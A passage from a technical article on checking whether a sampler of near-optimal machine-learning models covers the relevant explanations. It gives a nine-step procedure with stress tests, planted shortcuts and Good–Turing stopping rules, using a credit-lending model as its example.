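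Sampling only the ridge of exact minima can also miss explanations that matter. In the linear example, the ridge is a single point with a coefficient of 0.2, and the models with the opposite sign lie elsewhere within the tolerance. The larger set of models within the tolerance is also connected, but equal noise on both coefficients almost never reaches those with the opposite sign. Coverage depends more on whether the search is likely to move in the right direction than on whether a path exists.

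Another objection is that deep ensembles already give a fairly good sample of the Bayesian posterior, so there is no need to walk along a ridge. That is a good argument for using ensembles to sample typical models. But a model that is unusually easy to interpret is probably not typical, and finding one would require searching for interpretability.

### A procedure for choosing and checking a sampler

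No single test establishes coverage, but the following procedure combines the checks above to make it much less likely that a sampler misses something important without anyone noticing.

1. Write down the question in terms of the four choices. Set the tolerance, the metrics it applies to, and the smallest frequency worth detecting.
2. Divide the held-out data into separate parts for steering the search, checking the tolerance and measuring the result. Otherwise, a search that tries thousands of models will find some that pass by luck.
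3. Prepare stress tests in which likely cues conflict, such as familiar objects on new backgrounds or applicants whose income and debts are not in their usual relation. Set some of them aside until the end.
4. Train a first group of perhaps 20 networks independently, varying everything that would vary in practice. For a credit model that the lender updates every year, this includes the data.
5. Choose the main method. Use more retraining for frequencies, steered search for extremes, and training for disagreement for hidden shortcuts. Start any local search from several of the independent networks.
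6. Test whether the sampler recovers what is already known. Build a sample from half of the independent networks, and check how many of the predictions, leading features and signs in the other half it contains. For attributions, do this before any averaging and with the same random draws in the estimator.
7. Plant a shortcut in a copy of the training data, and check whether the sampler finds both models that use it and models that ignore it.
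8. Run the remaining stress tests on every model in the sample. If models that looked alike now separate into groups, the sample contains a difference that the earlier measurements missed, and the search should continue with that difference as a goal.
9. Stop according to a rule fixed in advance.

When to stop training more networks depends on the question. Detecting a solution that arises in a fraction $p$ of runs calls for about $3/p$ networks, and agreement among the first few is not a reason to stop early. If the solution to look for is unknown, one can group the independent networks by behavior. The number of groups with only one member, divided by the number of networks, is the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next run will show a new behavior. If 40 networks fall into groups of 31, 6, 2 and 1, the estimate is 1/40, or 2.5%. It applies only to independent runs and to differences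 that the chosen inputs reveal.

A steered search has no comparable guarantee. It is reasonable to stop when adding several new starting networks and doubling the search budget widens the range of scores or attributions by no more than a preset amount. The range found is still a lower bound on the true range.

If the budget runs out first, the developer should report how common a solution must be for the sample to be likely to include it. Twenty independent runs have at least a 95% chance of including any given solution that arises in at least 14% of runs. A lender that has trained only 20 networks can report this limit for the reasons it gives applicants, but it cannot rule out rarer solutions that would produce different reasons.
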